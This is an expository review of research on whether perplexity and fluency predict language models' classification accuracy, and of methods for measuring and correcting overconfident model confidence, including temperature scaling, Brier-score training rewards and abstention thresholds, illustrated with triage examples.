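The best evidence for a close link comes from *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). The models differed in size, training text, optimizer settings and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens). Some were Transformers and others used Mamba, a substantially different design.

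For each checkpoint, the researchers measured the loss on ordinary web text. Loss here means cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, and they calculated it per byte so that models with different tokenizers were comparable. They also measured the loss on the correct answers to nine sets of multiple-choice questions. One loss predicted the other through a simple curve:

$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{answers}}$$

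The two *E* terms are the lowest losses a model can reach with a given training text, and the researchers fitted *K* and *κ* to the data. Changing a model's size or optimizer settings hardly moved the curve, and changing the tokenizer or architecture usually moved it only slightly, but changing the training text moved it a lot. So if a Transformer and a Mamba model are trained on the same text and predict it equally well, they should assign similar probabilities to the correct answers.

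Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. They make the stronger claim that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity. They use this as a working assumption, which lets them compare model designs at small sizes with little compute.

The evidence supports a narrower claim, because a model's loss on correct answers can fall without its accuracy rising. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.02 and a wrong answer 0.03. A better text predictor might give them 0.04 and 0.06. Its loss on the correct answer is lower (3.2 instead of 3.9), but it still chooses the wrong one. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw something like this on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, where the curve fitted a group of Mamba models well even though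 their accuracy never rose above chance. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably as models grew.

The condition about training data also matters because someone choosing between models from two companies is almost always comparing models trained on different text. Changing the training text moved the curve most.

### Compressed models

Developers often compress a trained model so that it needs less memory or computation, for example by storing its internal numbers less precisely or removing some of them. This usually makes the model somewhat worse, so compression produces many versions of one model that have the same training data but differ in quality. Comparing them makes it easier to see whether perplexity and accuracy deteriorate together.

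In *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, Xu (2026) compressed models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families using four methods. The table shows how closely perplexity on encyclopedia text tracked accuracy on six tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean accuracy fell exactly in line with worsening perplexity.

| Task | What the model has to do | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation of a passage | 0.77 |
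| PIQA | Choose the practical way to do something | 0.75 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier science questions | 0.68 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder science questions | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Choose which of two names or nouns fits a sentence | 0.45 |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 0.20 |

Squaring the correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with perplexity accounts for 59% of the variation in accuracy on HellaSwag and 4% on BoolQ.

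Xu's explanation is that accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks highest, while perplexity depends on the size of the probabilities. If compression halves the probability of every option, perplexity gets worse but no answer changes. The tasks also differ in how much they resemble text prediction. In HellaSwag, the correct ending is usually the most natural one, so a model that predicts text well has nearly solved the task. In BoolQ, "yes" and "no" are equally fluent, so the model has to use the passage to determine which is correct.

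Most safety classification looks more like BoolQ, since the model reads a case and outputs one of a few short labels. But BoolQ was the only task in the study with single-token answers, so its low correlation could have a cause other than the answer format. Xu also attributes WinoGrande's low correlation to a filter that removed questions with giveaway wording. Filtering can't be the whole explanation, because HellaSwag also used a filter, to select wrong endings that would fool models, and it has the highest correlation of the six tasks.

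In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on financial tasks. They compressed Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, in six ways. The classification tasks included judging the sentiment of a financial sentence and answering yes-or-no questions about headlines on the gold market. The numerical tasks mostly required calculations from company reports and tables. The table shows average scores for five classification tasks and four numerical tasks. Higher scores and lower perplexity are better.

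| Version | Perplexity | Classification average | Numerical average | Gold headlines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 7.22 | 65.4 | 62.7 | 67.9 |
| SmoothQuant | 7.33 | 65.6 | 61.9 | 67.7 |
| GPTQ | 7.49 | 64.7 | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| AWQ | 7.62 | 64.1 | 61.0 | 68.2 |
| RTN | 7.96 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 |
| SparseGPT | 9.57 | 51.8 | 44.4 | 23.7 |
| Wanda | 18.17 | 46.5 | 21.9 | 41.9 |

Ranking the six compressed versions by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by average classification performance. But GPTQ did worse than AWQ on all four numerical tasks, despite having better perplexity.

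The result for classification looks encouraging only when averaged over the five tasks. On the gold headlines, Wanda scored 41.9 and SparseGPT 23.7, although Wanda's perplexity was nearly twice as high. An organisation that uses a model for one job needs to know how it performs on that job, and an average can hide a failure on a single task. Perplexity was useful for identifying the two badly damaged versions, but much less useful for choosing among the four with perplexities between 7.3 and 8.0.

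### Chemical language models

Perplexity can also keep improving while a model becomes less useful for classification. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in strings that represent molecules, much as a language model learns to predict words. They then tested the models on 36 tasks predicting molecules' properties, including seven classification tasks.

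Larger models had lower loss and mostly did better on the tasks. The researchers also studied longer training by saving one small model 17 times, from before training until it had gone through the data four times. They froze each saved version and trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier or predictor, on its internal representations. The loss kept falling, but on 26 of the 36 tasks the versions with lower loss tended to perform worse. Average performance peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

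Unfamiliar molecules do not explain the decline, because the loss on the molecules in the test tasks also fell. The model got better at predicting the strings that represent these molecules while getting worse at predicting their properties. When Sagawa and Kojima retrained the whole model for each task, performance levelled off early instead of declining. These models are much smaller than commercial language models and do not write prose, so the result may not carry over. But it shows that the link between loss and classification can depend on why the loss fell, since a larger model and a longer training run had different effects.

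### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on a limit to the capability of their models and use perplexity to measure it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026) reports that he considers perplexity a better measure than standard benchmarks, which he says are open to interpretation and can be gamed.

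OpenAI measures loss before post-training, on internal computer code that it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small drop in perplexity can therefore accompany a very large improvement in what models can do.

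Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures but objected that companies' figures are not comparable because each company measures loss on its own code. He also argued that perplexity doesn't correlate well with the full range of a model's capabilities, that companies could game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning after pretraining. Anthropic prefers to compare models on several measures at once.

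In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but Anthropic's internal index of capability gives them 127 and 142.5. The Rupture Brief attributes the gap to training after the measurement. This is one pair of models on one company's index, but it fits the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, whose curve covers pretraining but not what post-training adds. An organisation that sorts medical or security cases will normally use a post-trained model.

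Both sides are concerned with broad capability. Even if Pachocki is right that perplexity tracks it well, a hospital would still have to test how often a particular model misses emergencies.

### Good translators that miss grammatical errors

Perplexity is only one way to measure how well a model handles language. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared how well models translate with how well they classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. It tested 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, in up to 30 languages.

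In the translation task, a model translated English sentences into another language and back. A panel of three language models rated how much of the original meaning remained. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with a high level of written reasoning, scored 0.82 out of 1 on the harder half of the sentences.

In the grammar task, models judged whether a sentence contained an error, answering yes or no. Each language had 100 sentences, half of them with errors. One example, which was not used in the test, is Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand" with the wrong case ending on "Thailand". Burkert and colleagues scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for chance. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36, and the median model scored −0.02. On average, models flagged 44% of the sentences with errors and 46% of the correct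 ones.

These low scores mostly reflect how the researchers chose the sentences. Professional linguists wrote them to fool language models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five test models got it wrong. The researchers then kept the hardest ones. On sentences not selected for difficulty, models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90 on those sentences and 0.18 on the hard ones. The study therefore shows that a model can translate very well and detect ordinary grammatical errors reliably, yet do little better than chance on difficult cases.

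This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' theorem linking generating text to judging it, because the theorem concerns errors picked at random, while M-GATE uses errors picked for their difficulty.

Models that scored higher on translation also tended to score higher on grammar (correlation 0.56), but there were large exceptions. The GPT-5 family was among the best at translation but weak on grammar. Models from the French company Mistral were among the worst at translation but in the upper half on grammar.

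Written reasoning also affected the tasks differently. It improved translation in all 27 of Burkert and colleagues' comparisons. It raised most models' grammar scores, but reduced the grammar accuracy of xAI's Grok 4.20 from 60% to 49%. A setting that improves a model's writing can make its classifications worse, so developers need to test each setting on the classification task.

### Why fluency cannot sort the answers of one model

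Comparisons between models can help someone choose a model. But a nurse who has just received the label "routine" needs to know whether that particular label is right, and cannot learn this from a correlation between models.

Suppose readers rate the fluency of three models at 3, 4 and 5 out of 5, and the models are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Fluency and accuracy are perfectly correlated across the models. Now suppose a hospital chooses the third model, which gives 1,000 answers, 900 right and 100 wrong, all rated 5. Fluency cannot help anyone find the wrong answers because they have the same rating as the right ones, so its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones is 0.5.

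Statisticians call this problem restricted range. A measure can only separate cases if it varies among them, and a correlation shrinks when one of the variables hardly varies. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter, a standard formula gives the size of the effect. Let *r* be the correlation over the full range, and let *u* be the spread of fluency in the restricted group as a fraction of its original spread. The correlation in the restricted group is

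$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.15 if the spread of fluency shrinks to a fifth of its original size, and it disappears if all the answers are equally fluent.

Burkert and colleagues faced restricted range in their study. On their full set of translations, four leading models averaged between 4.33 and 4.51 out of 5, which made them hard to tell apart, so they based their main comparison on the 50 most difficult sentences, where the same models ranged from 3.96 to 4.22. To compare the automatic ratings with human ones, they chose equal numbers of good, middling and bad translations. They note that a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation even when the raters agree closely.

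Restricted range also limits what a low correlation proves. If fluency barely predicts accuracy among modern models, that may be because nearly all of them write well. Incoherent text can still be a useful warning that something has gone wrong. The pruned financial models, for example, often produced repetitive reasoning that never reached an answer. But when almost every answer is coherent, coherence is only weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

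Even if more fluent models are more accurate overall, a single model's more fluent answers can be less accurate. A triage model, for example, might write most smoothly about common complaints and mistake rare emergencies for them, which would make its wrong answers more fluent than many of its right ones. To test for this, researchers would have to compare right and wrong answers from the same model and look at missed emergencies separately.

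### Do more capable models know when they will fail?

Confidence is a more promising signal than fluency because it can vary between answers that are equally well written. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether more capable models are better at predicting their own mistakes, using models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families.

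In their first experiment, each model estimated the probability that it would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting any of them. Every model was overconfident. Most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this. Claude models were an exception, becoming less overconfident and better at telling the tasks apart as their general capability rose. Most of them were still worse at telling the tasks apart than several Llama and GPT models.

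Comparing discrimination across models is difficult because each model fails on different tasks. A strong model's failures may be harder to foresee because they may occur only on tasks that look easy but contain a hidden difficulty. The second experiment reduced this problem by using tasks chosen so that each model could solve half of them. Each model received nine tasks, one at a time, and could accept or decline each one. It earned $1 for a success and lost $1 for a failure, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every task. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per task offered.

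The models saw the results of their earlier attempts, but all of them remained overconfident. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made about zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the tasks, and its profits rose. Its discrimination did not improve, so the gain came from applying its existing rough ranking of tasks more selectively. This suggests that an organisation can benefit from a stricter threshold even if the model's confidence is only moderately informative.

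Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the probabilities they stated, and that the models did poorly because those probabilities were too high. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reached a less favourable conclusion, because its models kept answering as the penalty for errors rose. Both results can be correct, because Barkan and colleagues used equal rewards and penalties and so did not test whether models become cautious enough when the penalty for an error far exceeds the reward for a success, as it does in triage.

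In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Just four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination after finishing than at the start. Models that used written reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes worse.

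These experiments concern programming, and in the first two the model stated its confidence before doing any work. A classifier can report its confidence after choosing a label, and a developer need not rely on stated confidence. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, which may judge their own success better.

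Some later evidence suggests that accuracy alone does not solve the problem. Of the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro was by far the most accurate, but like the others it abstained too rarely. In training experiments, the calibration of base models did not vary with their accuracy, so the problem may come from what developers do to a model after pretraining.

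## Training experiments: what makes a model's confidence better or worse

Comparing different models cannot show whether overconfidence comes from pretraining or post-training, because the models usually differ in both. Researchers can separate the two by measuring one model's confidence before and after a training step.

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was right. The two matched closely in the base model. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives its calibration error as 0.7, which appears to be a percentage. The match was much worse after post-training. Post-training had not made the model less knowledgeable, since both versions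 did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a range of exams.

OpenAI published this result for one model and part of one test, without describing the post-training in detail, so it couldn't show which step made calibration worse. Calibration also differed greatly between models at the time. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

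### Why pretraining favours calibrated answers

Nakkiran and colleagues proposed an explanation for the good calibration of base models in November 2025. They measure confidence by agreement among samples, counting answers with the same meaning as one. Suppose a base model has 70% confidence on a large group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its training loss by making every wording of its favourite answer slightly less likely whenever its confidence is 70%. If *c* is the confidence and *a* the accuracy, changing *c* to *a* reduces the average loss per question by

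$$a\ln\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

In this example, the reduction is about 0.023. The reduction is zero only when confidence equals accuracy. Pretraining adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so a well-trained base model should have few such easy reductions left.

The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this type would lower its loss. They assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds any adjustment that is easy to learn.

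How easily a model learns an adjustment depends on the question. An answer of "Paris" might begin with "Paris", "It's" or "The capital". To make all these versions less likely, the model has to change its probabilities from the first token, so it needs an internal estimate of how likely it is to end up answering "Paris". Calibration therefore requires the model to be able to predict the distribution of its own answers before it writes anything, but not to know which answer is right.

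This leads to three predictions. A base model should be calibrated when it answers directly, in a word or a sentence. Post-training may break calibration if it optimises something other than the prediction loss. Written reasoning may also break it, because a model that has to work through a mathematics problem usually cannot predict its final answer before it starts.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in over 650 evaluations. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Two of the four datasets covered mathematics, one at school level and the other mostly at competition level. The remaining two covered trivia and factual questions chosen for their difficulty. The researchers gave each model five example questions with answers, then had it answer each test question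 50 times. A script or another language model grouped the answers by meaning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration error did not vary with their accuracy and was about the same whether they replied in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, and these were usually overconfident.

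To test the condition itself, the researchers also attached a small trainable module to each of five Qwen2.5 models and trained it to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the module predicted this distribution well, the original model was also well calibrated. The module predicted poorly for models using written reasoning and for the smallest model answering in sentences. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an organisation could use it as an early warning of poor calibration before experts have labelled any cases.

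The results have two limits that matter for safety work. First, they concern only confidence calibration, the weak notion under which overconfidence on one answer, such as "emergency", can cancel underconfidence on the other, "no emergency". Second, the theory requires questions that resemble the training text, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A hospital's abbreviated notes and local categories might also differ too much from the training text.

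### Which kinds of post-training do the damage

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which training step worsens calibration. The first was the base model, the second had been through supervised fine-tuning (the method behind instruction tuning), and the third had also been through direct preference optimisation, a form of preference alignment. The third version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

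This fits the theory. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same kind of loss as pretraining, so miscalibration still increases the loss. Preference training widens the gap between preferred and rejected responses, whether or not the resulting probabilities match any frequency. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can add another bias, because the model that scores responses during training may give higher scores to those that state high confidence, whatever their quality.

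However, post-training does not always harm calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of models that take both images and text, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration got worse on some sets of visual questions, but more often it improved.

All these experiments use questions with one right answer. Triage is harder in one respect, because two patients with identical notes can have different conditions. In such cases, even an ideal model would have to report a probability well short of certainty. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 models on a task with this kind of uncertainty. Each model received ten facts from a person's US census record and estimated whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The main test covered 160,000 people.

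The researchers measured the model's confidence in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A and B, averaged over both orders of the options. In the numeric format, the model wrote its confidence as a probability. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Calibration error, multiple choice | AUROC, multiple choice | Calibration error, numeric | AUROC, numeric |
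|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o mini, instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

On multiple-choice questions, the base models' probabilities clustered around 50%, while the instruction-tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100%. Llama 3 70B was underconfident by 7 percentage points before instruction tuning and overconfident by 22 points afterwards. Its AUROC stayed the same, so tuning changed its probabilities but did not improve how well it ranked people by income.

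Having the model write its confidence as a number improved calibration for most of the instruction-tuned models but slightly reduced discrimination. The results for base models were mixed. A developer who switches from a base model to an instruction-tuned one may therefore also need to change how they measure confidence.

The base models in this test were far from calibrated, unlike those in the studies by OpenAI and by Nakkiran and colleagues. One possible reason is that a census record rewritten as a multiple-choice question is unlike most training text. Another is that these models saw no worked examples, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues gave theirs five. Sorting patient records is more like the census task than like trivia, so an organisation should not assume that a base model will be calibrated when sorting them.

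A model could also rank people well but label them badly. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B had an AUROC of 0.84 but an accuracy of only 37%, because it predicted a high income for everyone. A different threshold would have produced much more accurate labels from the same scores. A conventional classifier trained on 1.5 million records did better than every language model, with an AUROC of 0.90 and a calibration error that rounded to zero.

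Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration by race. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores that were on average 17 points lower than those it gave Asian people with the same true chance of a high income. Most other models had no gap this large. In triage, a similar error could delay care for one group of patients even if the model were calibrated for patients overall.

### Why studies of written reasoning disagree

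Nakkiran and colleagues' third prediction was also correct. Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, because they were underconfident. On the school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers, so agreement was much lower than accuracy. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but overconfident on the harder mathematics.

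Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reasoning. They compared six reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering, with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four underlying models. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and, for each answer, chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on every measure of calibration and discrimination.

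Higher accuracy does not fully explain why the reasoning models' confidence was more reliable. On a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart, GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but had a lower calibration error (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64). When the researchers cut the reasoning short at different points, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as the reasoning progressed, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement.

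To find out which part of the reasoning helped, Yoon and colleagues removed parts of it and asked a model again for its answer and confidence. They used GPT-4.1 for most of the editing. The table shows the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on trivia.

| Reasoning available to the model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
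| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Considering alternative answers and backtracking mattered most. Explicitly assessing confidence helped only slightly.

Removing the hedging phrases made the model state either 95% or 65% confidence almost every time. These numbers were too high overall, but the 95% answers were generally right and the 65% answers were generally wrong, so stated confidence became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence therefore depended partly on the tone of the preceding text, and a more assured tone raised it while accuracy hardly changed.

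Mei and colleagues were less optimistic. They asked four reasoning models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) to rate their confidence in their answers on five datasets. The models were typically overconfident and often gave confidence above 85% even when wrong. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error across datasets was −1. A model that always gave the same high confidence would produce this pattern. At a constant 90%, for example, its calibration error would be 10 points on a dataset where it was right 80% of the time and 50 points on one where it was right 40%.

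More reasoning improved calibration only when it also improved accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased average accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where accuracy rose only a little, calibration error grew. On questions the models got wrong at every level of effort, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2.

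In another test, a fresh copy of the model looked for flaws in the reasoning and gave a new confidence estimate for the original answer. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude's worse.

These findings conflict less than they first appear to, because Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning ones, while Mei and colleagues examined how well calibrated reasoning models were and whether more reasoning improved their calibration. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident, as GLM-Z1 was. Yoon and colleagues also found that forcing models to reason for longer did not necessarily help, and that even their reasoning models rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

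The difference from Nakkiran and colleagues arises partly because the same model can be underconfident by one measure and overconfident by another. Suppose a model answers 100 mathematics problems many times each. The most common answer is right on 98 of them, but on average it appears in only 70% of the samples. Confidence measured by agreement among samples is then 28 points too low. Now suppose a user takes one sample per problem, and the model states 95% confidence each time. About 70% of those answers are right, so stated confidence is 25 points too high.

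The tasks also differ in how much the answer depends on reasoning. Recalling a fact takes little working out, so reasoning lets the model check its answer without making that answer much harder to predict in advance. In mathematics, the final answer often depends on the reasoning. Triage might resemble either task, depending on whether a case matches a familiar pattern or requires the model to combine several findings.

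Calibration also varied widely among reasoning models from one company. Scale, an AI company, tested four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The o1 model from December 2024 answered 8% of the questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 93%. The later o3 answered 20% correctly, with an average stated confidence of 55%. Calibration error was 83% for o1 and 34% for o3, mainly because o3's stated confidence was much lower.

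### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a model's probabilities without retraining the model. A model computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, *T*, before this conversion. A developer tries different values of *T* on a set of labelled cases and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, which reduces overconfidence.

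With two labels, a probability *p* becomes

$$p'=\frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T}+(1-p)^{1/T}}$$

When *T* is 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A 90% probability means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. The table shows the same correction for four calls.

| | Original probability of an emergency | Probability after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Call A | 99% | 91% |
| Call B | 90% | 75% |
| Call C | 20% | 33% |
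| Call D | 2% | 12.5% |

If 75% of calls like Call B are emergencies, the scaled probability is calibrated and the original was too high. Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the calls, because larger odds always have a larger square root, so the AUROC stays the same. If the model wrongly ranks an emergency below a harmless call, scaling cannot correct the mistake. The most probable label also stays the same, since a probability of 50% remains 50%.

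Scaling can still change what a dispatcher does. With a 5% threshold, the dispatcher would dismiss Call D before scaling and flag it afterwards. Lowering the threshold to about 0.28% on the original probabilities would have the same effect. Scaling lets the dispatcher base the threshold on the actual harm from each kind of error, but it does not improve the trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms.

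With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives one case probabilities of 52%, 24% and 24%, and another 50%, 49% and 1%. It is more confident in the first case. When *T* is 2, its confidence falls to 42% in the first case and 47% in the second.

A single temperature moves all probabilities towards or away from an even split, so it cannot fix a model that overestimates the chance of an emergency at every level of probability. It also has no effect on a reported probability of exactly 100%. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini gave a confidence of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions. Any correction based only on the reported confidence must treat all those answers alike.

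That study used a different correction, which first transforms the raw confidence. After correction, the average calibration error was below 5% on most test sets. The worst result, 7.4%, was on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. *DiCal* (2026), which proposes another correction for post-trained models, warns that better calibration may lead users to trust outputs that can still be wrong.

A temperature chosen on one set of cases may not suit another. Suppose scaling lowers a probability of 90% to 75%, but after a new illness starts to spread, only 60% of the calls given that probability are emergencies. The scaled probability is then 15 points too high. The dispatcher has to label some of the new calls to detect this error.

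### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing for the same reason that accuracy-only tests do. In their method, the model writes an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward subtracts the Brier score for that answer. If *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

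$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

With 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. With 50% confidence, they earn 0.75 and −0.25. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward works out as

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals *p*, so the reward is highest for calibrated confidence. The first term grows with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right also raises the reward.

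If the reward subtracted the log loss instead of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer could get a higher reward than the model's best answer. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would get 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The deliberately wrong answer would get the higher reward whenever the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score prevents this because its penalty has an upper limit.

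The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. To create uncertainty, they left out one or both of the relevant paragraphs in two thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The table shows stated confidences, except for those from the separate classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the first was right.

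| | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | AUROC, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary reward plus separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
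| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the training task, the Brier reward reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The model trained with the ordinary reward had a calibration error equal to its error rate on both sets of tasks, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have the same scores, so the ordinary-reward model's confidence was useless for deciding which answers to check.

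The base model's stated confidence was also poor. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models, but they measured confidence by agreement among samples, and pretraining does not require a model to describe that agreement correctly in words.

Most of the improvement came from the Brier reward. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the reward still had an error of only 0.09 when told to skip the analysis.

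Damani and colleagues also measured the probability that the ordinary model assigned to the tokens of its answer. This probability had a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually reached an answer during its reasoning and then wrote it with high probability. But its AUROC on the training task was 0.72, the highest of any method. Although the probabilities were too high, they tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, so a correction fitted to labelled answers could make them more useful.

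Calibration worsened when the tasks changed. The calibration error of the Brier-trained model rose from 0.03 to 0.21, and that of the separate classifier from 0.07 to 0.24. The Brier-trained model was still the best of the four, but an average error of 21 percentage points is far too large for a dispatcher who needs to distinguish a 2% risk from a 10% risk. On unfamiliar tasks, the model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

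A second experiment, on mathematics, suggested a trade-off between calibration and accuracy. Adding a short stage of supervised training before training with the new reward reduced calibration error on other tasks from 0.25 to 0.18 but also reduced accuracy on them from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Both experiments used a fairly small model, and neither included real triage or security cases. The reward also treats all wrong answers alike, so an organisation would still have to apply its own threshold to the model's confidence to reflect the greater harm of a missed emergency.

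### Abstention thresholds and conformal prediction

An organisation can also have the model abstain whenever its confidence is below a threshold. If the confidence is calibrated and the threshold is 95%, no more than 5% of the remaining answers should be wrong on average. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* tested this rule after correcting the models' confidence, and the error rate among the remaining answers was roughly at or below the expected limit.

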